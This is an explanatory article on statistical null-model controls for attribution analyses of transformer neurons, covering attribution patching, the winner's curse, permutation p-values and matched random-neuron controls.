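# Null model controls in attribution analyses of transformer neurons

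## Neurons, attribution scores and null models

A null model control tests a statistical finding by repeating the analysis on a version of the data, or of the system under study, built to lack the claimed relation. The researcher then compares the two results. In research on large language models, such controls matter most for attribution analyses, in which researchers score every neuron in a model for some behaviour, such as doing arithmetic or answering in French, then keep the highest scorers and report what they do. A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so some will score well by chance, and measuring the highest scorers again on the data used to select them overstates their effect (the winner's curse). A null model control shows how much of the reported effect the procedure would produce without any real relation.

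### What a neuron computes

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave in place what was already there. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, accordingly write it as a running sum over layers:

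$$r^{(\ell)} = r^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns it into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of being the next token.

Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. Most recent models use a gated MLP, for which Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, give the formula

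$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP at one token position, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Neuron $i$ owns row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$, row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, so the formula comes apart into single neurons:

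$$a_i = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}^{(i)} \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

The neuron uses its two input vectors to compute a single number, the activation $a_i$, from the residual stream. It then multiplies its output vector by $a_i$ and adds the result to the stream. The output vector is the same for every prompt, so only $a_i$ varies. Older models such as GPT-2 have one input vector per neuron, but their neurons otherwise work the same way. A neuron has one activation per token position, so any study needs a rule for selecting or averaging these activations.

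The Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page lists 34 layers with 10,240 hidden units each for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. That makes 348,160 neurons. The model's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, a quarter of the number of neurons in a single layer, so the output vectors of a layer's neurons cannot all be linearly independent. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) studied a larger model with 64 layers and 27,648 neurons per layer, about 1.77 million in all.

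Much interpretability research has moved from neurons to other units because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons are more useful units of analysis than their reputation suggests. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb form, and ablating them nearly removed that preference.

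### Ways of scoring a neuron

An attribution score is a number that estimates how much a neuron contributes to a chosen output or behaviour. The cheapest kind compares averages. Take one set of prompts that shows the behaviour, $A$, and one that does not, $B$, and compute

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{A} - \bar a_i^{B}}{s_i}$$

where the bars denote means and $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation, the neuron's typical spread within the two sets. Some studies leave out the division, but then neurons with large activations have a head start. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses this standardised gap to measure how far a neuron's activity on one language lies from its activity on the others. The score is purely correlational. A neuron may fire for French and have no influence on whether the model goes on writing French.

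Finding out whether the output depends on a neuron takes an intervention. In activation patching the researcher runs a prompt, replaces the neuron's activation $a_i$ with the value $a_i'$ that it takes on an alternative prompt, recomputes the later layers and records the change in some output number $M$, often the difference between two logits:

$$\Delta_i = M(a_i) - M(a_i')$$

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat this quantity as the true causal effect and judge faster scores against it. Measuring it takes one extra run for each neuron on each prompt pair, or 348 million runs for Gemma 3 4B and a thousand pairs.

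Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a straight-line estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_i = (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

The last factor, the gradient, is the rate at which $M$ changes when the activation changes slightly. If the activation is 2.5 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies every gradient, so the method scores all components with three passes per prompt pair, as *AtP* (2024) points out. A high score requires both a difference in activation and a sizeable gradient. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The keys on the table", which takes the verb *are*, and "The key on the table", which takes *is*. Many neurons may respond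 differently to *keys* and *key*, but only those whose activity affects the choice of verb have a sizeable gradient.

The linear approximation can be inaccurate. Zhang and Wang show that the leading error grows with the square of the activation difference and with the curvature of $M$, and that most of the curvature comes from the layers downstream of the neuron. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two curvatures were barely correlated. Correcting for the component's curvature alone made the estimates worse than leaving them uncorrected. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. A unit can therefore reach the top of a ranking because its score was badly estimated.

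Integrated gradients reduce the problem by measuring the gradient at several points between the two activations and taking the average:

$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\,a_i' + \frac{k}{n}(a_i - a_i')}$$

Suppose $M$ rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. A neuron at 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative has a true effect of 1. Attribution patching uses the gradient at 3, which is zero, so it misses the neuron. Along the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so integrated gradients give the true effect, $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$. When only one neuron moves, the formula approaches the exact patching effect as $n$ grows. But moving each neuron separately would take more compute than patching, so practical implementations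 move many neurons of a layer together, and then only the sum of their scores approaches the exact effect. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes, and set $a_i'$ to zero where no alternative prompt exists. A variant in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) moves the network's input instead and adds up the influence that passes through the neuron along the path.

A fourth approach trains a classifier to predict the behaviour from all the neurons at once. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, took it to look for neurons that predict hallucination, the production of plausible but false answers. Their input for each neuron is its share of the MLP's output,

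$$f_i = \frac{|a_i|\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\rVert}{\lVert \text{MLP}(x)\rVert}$$

and the classifier is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty: training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, where $w_i$ is the weight on neuron $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the fit does the scoring and the selecting in one step. These weights are correlational too, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge before they go on to intervene on the neurons. They also need care in reading. If two neurons carry the same signal, the penalty favours using one and dropping the other, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that L1 selection did in fact pick representatives out of clusters of correlated neurons. A weight of zero therefore does not mean that a neuron plays no part.

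Attribution patching and integrated gradients, by contrast, approximate a causal effect, though only that of one particular replacement on one set of prompts. They still have the selection problem, because causal estimates from a finite sample are noisy and ranking neurons by them tends to favour those whose scores the noise happened to raise.

### From prompts to a claim

Han and colleagues' study is an example of the full usual pipeline. They asked whether language models, like human brains, use separate machinery for language and for formal, social and physical reasoning. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from these four domains. For each task, they built pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers ("86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 ="), and kept only the pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly.

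Next they computed attribution-patching scores at the last token before the answer and summed them over the pairs of a task. Among the neurons with positive scores, they kept the top 0.1%, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The formula and the cut-off make up the ranking rule, and the neurons it keeps are the selected set. The rule also includes details such as how to treat negative scores. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scores connections between components and ranks them by absolute value, so it can select a connection that works against the right answer.

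Han and colleagues compared the sets of neurons selected for each task using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap averaged 12.9% for pairs of tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for pairs from different domains.

The next step was ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with another value to see what changes. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's mean over some dataset, or its value on another input. Zero is the simplest choice, but a neuron may never be at zero in normal operation, so the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the loss of the neuron's information. Han and colleagues mainly used values from the alternative prompt. They selected neurons on one task and ablated them on another, because damage to the task used for selection would have been unsurprising. Accuracy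 fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks shared a domain and by 2.5% when they did not. From the overlaps and the accuracy drops, they concluded that the models have a modular architecture resembling the brain's.

A cut-off of 0.1% selects the same number of neurons whatever their scores. The same steps would still produce a set of neurons for each task in a network with no specialised neurons, with some overlap between sets and some drop in accuracy. Interpreting the real results requires knowing roughly how large that overlap and drop would be.

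### What a null model is

A null model is a version of the analysis in which the claimed relation is absent by construction while other, stated properties remain. "Model" here means a statistical hypothesis about how the results would arise if the claim were false, not a neural network, although one kind of null model does involve building a second network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found responses to social scenes in a dead fish, sets out the procedure. Choose a test statistic $T$, a single number such as an accuracy drop or an overlap. Compute it for the real analysis, which gives $T_{\text{obs}}$, and for $B$ random draws from the null model, which give $T_1, \dots, T_B$. These $B$ values sample the null distribution. The p-value is

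$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the draws that do at least as well as the real result. The added ones keep the p-value from ever reaching zero, which no finite number of draws could justify. If none of 20 draws matches the real result, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048; with 100 draws it is about 0.0099.

A null distribution can be used both to compute a p-value and to judge the size of an effect. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, a paper on maps of brain wiring, distinguishes these uses as inference and benchmarking. In a neuron study, if ablating the selected set lowers accuracy by 12 points and ablating random neurons reliably lowers it by 10, the p-value may be tiny, but the choice of neurons accounts for only 2 of the 12 points.

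What a null model can show depends on what it preserves and what it randomizes. Han and colleagues tested their overlap result by shuffling the domain labels among the 46 tasks 10,000 times. This preserves every selected set and the overlap between each pair of tasks, and randomizes only which tasks belong to which domain. The result (p < 0.0001) is good evidence that overlap is related to domain. It doesn't explain why, because tasks about people's feelings share vocabulary as well as a kind of reasoning, and the shuffle breaks up both groupings at once. Han and colleagues ran separate controls for similarity of meaning.

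Váša and Mišić (2022), in *Null models in network neuroscience*, describe nulls as ranging from liberal ones, which preserve few properties, to conservative ones, which preserve many. Random-neuron controls span a similar range. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) draws five random sets per label from the unselected MLP neurons of all layers, matching only the number of neurons. The control in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* also matches their layers and shifts each random neuron's activation by the same standardised amount as in the real intervention. A larger effect than the looser control's could arise merely because the selected neurons sit in influential layers or because the intervention shifted their activations more, and the stricter control rules out both explanations.

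Two nulls can also test different explanations for an effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies directions in activation space instead of neurons, uses both a random direction with the same statistical spread as the real activations and a direction fitted to shuffled labels. The random direction tests whether any typical perturbation would change the output, and the shuffled fit tests whether the fitting procedure produces the effect without real labels. Shuffling also changed how often particular answer options occurred together in the training items, which the paper reports but does not control for.

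Most controls in neuron studies belong to one of three kinds.

| Null model | What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | Which neurons make up the set | The trained network, the prompts and labels, the number of neurons; with matching, also their layers or typical activation | Do the selected neurons matter more than other neurons of the same number and kind? |
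| Shuffled labels | Which prompt carries which label | The trained network, every activation, the number of prompts per label | How strong a result do scoring and selection give when the labels mean nothing? |
| Randomised network | Some or all of the trained weights | The architecture, the prompts and labels, any weights left untouched | Does the result depend on what the network learned in training? |

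## Why the top-ranked neurons look special even in noise

Suppose a researcher runs 100 prompts through Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons, and randomly labels half the prompts A and half B. No neuron has any real relation to the labels. The researcher then scores every neuron by the standardised gap $d_i$ between its mean activations in the two groups, and keeps the top 0.1% by absolute score. How strong will those neurons look?

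### What chance produces

A mean of 50 activations varies by chance, with variance $s^2/50$, where $s$ is the neuron's standard deviation. The difference between two such means has a standard error, or typical chance size, of

$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} = 0.2\,s$$

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score, $z_i = d_i / 0.2$. When a neuron has no relation to the labels, its z-score approximately follows the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

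A two-sided p-value below 0.05 corresponds to $|z|$ above 1.96. Each neuron has a 5% chance of exceeding that value, so the expected number that do is 0.05 × 348,160 = 17,408.

The top 0.1% is 348 neurons. In a standard normal distribution, 0.1% of values lie more than 3.29 from zero, so the cut-off falls near $c = 3.29$. The mean of the values beyond a cut-off is the height of the curve there, $\varphi(c)$, divided by the area of the tail, $1 - \Phi(c)$:

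$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|z| \;\big|\; |z| > c\,\big] = \frac{\varphi(c)}{1 - \Phi(c)} = \frac{0.00178}{0.0005} \approx 3.55$$

Multiplying by 0.2 turns this back into a standardised gap of about 0.71. This gap is Cohen's $d$, for which 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The researcher therefore has 348 neurons with a fairly large average effect, each with a p-value of about 0.001 or less, from meaningless labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that the dead salmon's apparent responses also came from running many tests without correcting for their number.

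On 100 fresh prompts, the expected effect of the same neurons is zero, because the chance variation that put them at the top was specific to the first set of prompts. If a neuron was more active on A the first time, its effect on the fresh prompts should count as positive if it is more active on A again and negative if it is less active on A. Averaging absolute gaps instead would give about 0.16 even for neurons with no effect, because positive and negative gaps would no longer cancel out.

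Here the winner's curse accounts for the entire measured effect, whereas with real effects it accounts for only part. The cut-off of 3.29 corresponds to a measured gap of 0.66, so a neuron whose true gap is 0.5 passes only when chance adds at least 0.16 to its measured gap. This happens about 21% of the time, and in those cases the measured gap averages 0.77, more than 50% larger than the true gap.

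More prompts reduce the problem slowly, since the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. With 500 prompts per group instead of 50, the top 0.1% of neurons in pure noise would still have a mean gap of about 0.22. That mean depends on the fraction of neurons kept and very little on the total number, but the highest single score rises with the total. Among 348,160 independent neurons, the highest $|z|$ has a median of about 4.75, which is a gap of 0.95 with 50 prompts per group.

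### Neurons that vary together

Many neurons in a network respond to the same features of a prompt, so when chance gives one of them a high score, it tends to raise the others' scores too. This doesn't change the expected count of 17,408, because an expected count is the sum of the neurons' individual chances, whether or not the neurons are independent.

Correlation does change how much the count varies around its expected value. If the neurons were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{348{,}160 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 129$. A researcher who found 20,000 neurons below p = 0.05 would be 20 standard deviations above expectation and might well take that as overwhelming evidence. If the neurons instead came in groups of 100 with identical scores, there would be only about 3,480 separate scores, each counted a hundred times, and the standard deviation would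 be about 1,290. The same count of 20,000 would then be only two standard deviations above expectation.

By contrast, the median of the highest $|z|$ falls from 4.75 to about 3.72, because 3,480 separate scores give fewer chances of an extreme one. Real networks presumably lie somewhere between these two cases, but nobody knows in advance where. A formula that assumes independence is therefore unreliable, and it's safer to get the null distribution by shuffling the actual data.

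### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists faced the same selection problem in brain scans, which divide the brain into about 100,000 small cubes called voxels. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call an analysis circular when its assumptions distort its results. Their main concern is "double dipping", or using the same data to select voxels and to measure the effect in them. They checked all 134 functional brain-scan papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42%) contained at least one such analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that these papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion could be small or could affect a side issue.

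This selection bias can also be very large. One demonstration used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The analysis used all the scanning runs to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. It then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, although the voxel selection had already used both. The classifier identified both the category of object and the judgement with more than 90% accuracy, and it did equally well on random numbers put through the same steps.

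The even-numbered runs had been used in choosing the voxels, so they were not an independent test. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but remained significant. The original finding about the judgement was therefore spurious, and the one about object category was real but inflated. Nobody could have told which was which from the original accuracies. Researchers studying neurons make the same mistake if they rank neurons on all their prompts and only then divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.

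Strict selection criteria don't remove the bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They successfully located the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for the number of voxels. But noise affected which voxels were selected at the region's edges, favoring those whose noise raised their measured activity in condition A. When A was then compared with B in the selected voxels, the difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, although the true difference was zero.

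### Measuring on held-out prompts

The usual remedy is to select neurons on one half of the data and measure them on the other. In the worked example, each half would have 25 prompts per group, which raises the standard error from 0.2 to 0.28. The top 348 neurons would therefore have an even larger mean gap on the selection half, about 1.0, but their expected gap on the other half would be zero.

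Holding out some of the data makes the selection less reliable. The neuron with a true gap of 0.5, which was selected 21% of the time with all the prompts, is now selected about 6% of the time. Cross-validation recovers some of the loss by holding out each part of the data in turn, but the researcher has to select the neurons afresh each time.

The noise in the two halves also has to be independent. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn against putting alternate moments of one scan into different halves, because noise persists from one moment to the next. A neuron study has a similar problem when its prompts are written from a few templates. If a template appears in both halves, a quirk of its wording will raise the same neurons' scores in both, so all prompts from one template should go in the same half.

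Researchers sometimes avoid splitting the data by selecting neurons on a different quantity, such as average activity over both groups, and then testing the difference between groups. This can work in some designs but not others. Suppose there are 80 A prompts and 20 B prompts, and the selection gives the two group means equal weight. The B mean is noisier, so the most active neurons will tend to be those whose B mean is high by chance, which biases the later comparison towards B.

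*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how much a top-ranked component's score can drop on held-out data. Robbani looked for attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, in Mistral-7B where the distances between the model's representations of demographic groups match the differences between those groups' survey answers. For groups defined by age and political party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74 on the data used to choose it and 0.59 to 0.63 on held-out data. For race and religion, the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The weaker correlation fell proportionally more, as expected if noise made up more of the score that got the head selected.

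A held-out effect is free of the winner's curse, but it may not be specific to the selected units. Robbani also applied the same selection and held-out scoring to 1,024 random projections of the residual stream (random mixtures of its dimensions). For groups defined by education and income, the heads scored 0.54 and the random projections 0.49. This small gap is weak evidence that individual heads carry information the stream as a whole does not.

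A good held-out score for a set also doesn't show that each member belongs in it. For religion and party, Robbani repeated the selection on 200 random halves of the groups, and the head that ranked first most often did so in 87 of them. A paper based on any of the other 113 halves would have singled out a different head.

Splitting the data also leaves confounds in place. If the French prompts are longer than the English ones, they are longer in both halves, so neurons that respond to length will pass the held-out test for French.

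### The Monte Carlo p-value

Even on held-out prompts, an effect needs to be compared with what chance would produce. The Monte Carlo p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, where $k$ is the number of the $B$ null values that are at least as large as the real result $T_{\text{obs}}$. If the null hypothesis is true, the real analysis and the $B$ randomised ones give $B+1$ results of the same kind, so $T_{\text{obs}}$ is equally likely to take any place in their ranking, leaving ties aside. When $k$ null values are at least as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$, it ranks in place $k+1$, and the probability of ranking at least that high is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. The 1 in the numerator counts the real result.

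*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using $k/B$ instead produces too many false positives, even though $k/B$ is an unbiased estimate of how often the null model would match the real result. With 20 draws, $k/B$ is at most 0.05 when $k$ is 0 or 1. Under the null hypothesis this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended false positive rate of 5%.

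The error gets much worse with many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had a real effect, about 30 would get an estimated p-value of exactly zero. With the same number of permutations, the expected number for the 348,160 neurons in the worked example is about 348. No correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero multiplied by any number of tests is still zero.

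The smallest p-value the correct formula can give is $1/(B+1)$, about 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. With 20 draws, the real result reaches the 5% level only if it exceeds every null value, since a single null value at least as large raises $p$ to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 draws, up to four null values can be at least as large as the real result while $p$ stays below 0.05. A p-value at the minimum partly reflects the number of draws. With 20 draws, an effect far above all the null values and one just above them both get 0.048.

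### Exchangeability

The ranking argument assumes that the real data and the shuffled data are alike when the null hypothesis is true. The formal condition is exchangeability: the joint probability distribution of the observations stays the same under any reordering,

$$(X_1, \dots, X_n) \overset{d}{=} (X_{\pi(1)}, \dots, X_{\pi(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". For label permutation, $X_j$ is the whole list of neuron activations on prompt $j$. The condition concerns prompts and not neurons, so the neurons can be correlated in any way. As Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, point out, exchangeability is also weaker than independence. Normally distributed observations with equal means and variances, for example, are exchangeable if every pair has the same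 correlation.

Prompts in a dataset are often not exchangeable, so a researcher can't shuffle their labels freely. Suppose a dataset covers ten topics, and prompts on the same topic produce similar activations. If every topic has both A and B prompts, the researcher can shuffle labels within each topic. If each topic has only one label, the researcher has to reassign labels to whole topics. With five A topics and five B topics, there are only 252 possible labellings, however many prompts each topic contains. Winkler and colleagues call such groups of prompts exchangeability blocks.

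A third variable can also confound the test. Winkler and colleagues give the example of testing for a difference between the sexes when age also affects the measurement. Even if sex has no effect, people of different ages are not interchangeable. In the French example, the third variable is prompt length, so a significant result could come from either length or language.

Hemerik and Goeman (2014) explain in *Exact testing with random permutations* why the set of shuffles must form a group in the mathematical sense. It must contain the original order, and carrying out any two of its shuffles in a row must give another member of the set. "Balanced" shuffles, which move exactly 25 of the 50 prompts in each group to the other group, do not meet these requirements. A researcher might use only these because they break up the real grouping most thoroughly, but tests that use them reject true null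 hypotheses too often. Drawing at random from all possible shuffles, and counting the original order as one of them, keeps the error rate at or below the chosen level.

### The max-statistic test

A researcher who wants to claim that one particular neuron is related to the labels has to allow for the other 348,159 that could have come out on top. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

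$$\frac{0.05}{348{,}160} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-7}$$

With $B$ permutations, a p-value cannot be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, so reaching this threshold requires $B + 1$ to be at least 348,160 / 0.05, or 6,963,200. With that minimum of about seven million permutations, a neuron's score would have to exceed its null score in every one.

The max-statistic test needs far fewer permutations. For each one, the researcher shuffles the labels, scores every neuron and records only the highest absolute score. These maxima form the null distribution for the highest absolute score with the real labels. At least one false positive occurs exactly when the highest null score passes the threshold, so a threshold that the maximum passes in only 5% of permutations limits the chance of *any* false positive to 5%. Every neuron whose absolute score exceeds this threshold counts as significant.

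Hundreds of permutations are enough because the test only requires estimating the 5% point of one distribution, whereas Bonferroni requires a one-in-seven-million point for each neuron. In principle 19 permutations would be enough, since 1/20 is 0.05, but the result would then depend on a single unusual shuffle. With 999, the best real score has to beat the 50th-largest null maximum to be significant at the 5% level, and a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007.

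The test also adapts to correlation between neurons. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) gives the probability that the highest of $V$ independent scores passes a threshold $t$ as $1 - F(t)^V$, where $F(t)$ is the probability that one score stays at or below $t$. For 348,160 independent neurons, a 5% chance that at least one passes corresponds to a threshold of about 5.26 for $|z|$, or a gap of 1.05, which is practically the same as Bonferroni. The best neuron in pure noise has a typical gap of 0.95, so it usually fails to reach this threshold. If the neurons came in identical groups of 100, the correct threshold would be 4.33, or a gap of 0.87, but Bonferroni would stay at 5.26 and miss real effects between the two. Permutation finds the lower threshold without a formula because each shuffle moves a prompt's label but keeps its activations together, which preserves the correlations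 between neurons.

The scores need a common scale. If the researcher used raw differences in activation, a few neurons with very large activations would supply nearly all the maxima, and the threshold would be far too high for the rest. Winkler and colleagues recommend statistics whose null distribution does not depend on such unknown scales, and a standardised gap meets this condition. A significant maximum is good evidence that the neuron's effect isn't zero, but it is still subject to the winner's curse, so the size of the effect needs to be measured on fresh prompts.

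### No association, or no more than other neurons

Shuffled labels and random sets of neurons test different null hypotheses. Geneticists make the same distinction when they test whether a set of genes behaves differently in two groups of patients. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) calls the first kind of null hypothesis self-contained. It states that no gene in the set is associated with the patient groups. The second kind, called competitive, states that genes in the set are associated with the patient groups at most as often as genes outside it.

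Label permutation tests a self-contained null. Shuffling the labels removes the association for every neuron, so no neuron has an effect under the null model. This is true even when the test statistic compares the set with the rest of the network. Goeman and Bühlmann point out that permuting patients with such a statistic still tests the hypothesis that no gene at all is associated.

Drawing random neuron sets belongs with the competitive null, because every association between neurons and labels stays in place.

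Tests of the self-contained and competitive nulls can give opposite results. Suppose every neuron in a model has a true gap of 0.3 between French and English prompts, which is conceivable given how much the two kinds of text differ. With enough prompts, a test will reject the self-contained null for any set of neurons, even a randomly chosen one, although the competitive null is true for every set. Goeman and Bühlmann make a similar point about comparing cancerous with normal tissue, where so many genes differ that rejecting the self-contained null may be of little interest.

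In the worked example, the top 348 neurons have a mean absolute gap of 0.71 on the prompts used for selection, compared with about 0.16 for random sets of 348. A random-neuron control run on those prompts would give the smallest p-value the number of draws allows, even though no neuron has any relation to the labels. Random sets do not correct for the winner's curse, because they are not selected for their scores. They are informative only when the researcher measures both the top-ranked and random sets on held-out prompts.

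The controls also differ in what counts as repeating the experiment. For a p-value from shuffled labels, repeating it means using new prompts with the same neurons, while for one from random neuron sets it means using new neurons with the same prompts. The random-set p-value therefore provides no evidence that the result would hold for other prompts. A researcher could draw 999 random sets, test them all on a single pair of prompts and report p = 0.001. Goeman and Bühlmann criticise a genetic method on these grounds because its developers claimed that it could give meaningful results without any experimental replication.

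Goeman and Bühlmann also object that the standard competitive test in genetics ignores correlation between genes, because its formula treats them as independent draws. They simulated 10,000 genes in sets of 100, with no real effects. At a nominal level of 0.1%, the test rejected 0.06% of the sets when the genes were uncorrelated, 0.7% when the correlation within sets was 0.3, and 4.9% when it was 0.5. They strongly recommend against tests that treat genes as the sampling unit.

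That advice applies only in part to neuron studies. A medical study is meant to generalise to new patients, but a claim that certain neurons in one network matter more than others concerns only that network's neurons, all of which are available for comparison. Ablating a random set also measures its joint effect directly, without assuming independence. Correlation is still a concern, however, because top-ranked neurons often vary together, so their effects add up, while the effects of randomly chosen neurons partly cancel. The random sets can then give too narrow a null distribution, and the selected set may stand out because its neurons vary together.

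Gene-set tests also assume that the set was chosen before anyone saw the data. A set of top-ranked neurons breaks that assumption. If the researcher shuffles the labels but keeps the selected neurons fixed and recomputes their effect on the same prompts, the real labels have an advantage because only they were used to choose the neurons. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to repeat the scoring and selection after every shuffle.

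## Controls that draw random sets of neurons

A random-neuron control compares the damage from ablating the selected neurons with the damage from ablating many random sets of neurons on the same held-out prompts. Random neurons can differ from the selected ones in many ways unrelated to the behaviour, so the researcher has to decide which properties the random sets should share with the selected set.

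### Matching the random sets

Setting a set $S$ of neurons in one layer to zero changes the residual stream at a token position by

$$\Delta = -\sum_{i \in S} a_i\, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

The damage can depend on how many neurons the set contains, which layer they write to, how active they are and how long their output vectors are. Each of these is an alternative explanation for the effect, which the researcher can rule out by matching the random sets on that property.

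The loosest control matches only the number of neurons. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of a general-purpose audio model, compares neurons that respond to one class of sound, such as a music genre, with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Silencing the class-specific neurons changed the model's accuracy on particular genres, while silencing the random ones had no effect. This rules out the explanation that silencing any set of that size would change accuracy in the same way.

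The selected neurons may also sit in fragile layers. To control for this, the researcher counts the selected neurons in each layer and randomly draws the same number from the rest of that layer. Layers can differ enormously in fragility. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers at a time from a small language model and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. A draw that included the first layer gave a perplexity of 204,370, while draws without it averaged 350.

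Some studies use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, including the matrices of the attention block. Their random sets should match the selected set by matrix type (the projection type) as well as by layer, since losing part of one type may do more harm than losing part of another. MLP hidden units already match in type. Matching by type matters most when the units are very different, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which studied sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of these components but up to 41% of a selected set, so an unmatched draw would consist almost entirely of attention heads.

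A ranking rule may also favour highly active neurons, and zeroing these removes more from the residual stream. To match on activity, the researcher measures how often each neuron fires and its mean activation, without using the labels, and then builds the control set by replacing each selected neuron with an unselected one from the same layer that has similar values. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this match on features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of many rarely active directions. They compared features that respond to a single word with random features whose mean activation was within a factor of two. Removing a single-word feature lowered that word's logit more than removing a comparison feature did, even among the least active quarter.

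The last property to match is weight norm, the length of a neuron's weight vectors. If two neurons have equal activation, the one with the longer output vector changes the stream more. Matching both activation and output norm equalises the size of each neuron's contribution, $|a_i|\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\rVert$, but the sums of the contributions can still differ in length. The sum of 348 contributions of length 1 has length 348 if they all point the same way, but only $\sqrt{348} \approx 18.7$ if they are mutually perpendicular. Top-ranked neurons often push in similar directions, so a random set matched neuron by neuron may change the stream much less. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), another study of sparse autoencoder features, instead adds random features one at a time until the length of their combined contribution is close to that of the selected features.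 The two sets may then contain different numbers of features.

### Which units may enter the draw

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues gave an earlier formal version of the random-set control in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They tested circuits, which are sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that researchers believe carry out a task. For each comparison, they drew 100 random circuits, building each one by following random paths from the model's input to its output until they had collected a chosen number of connections.

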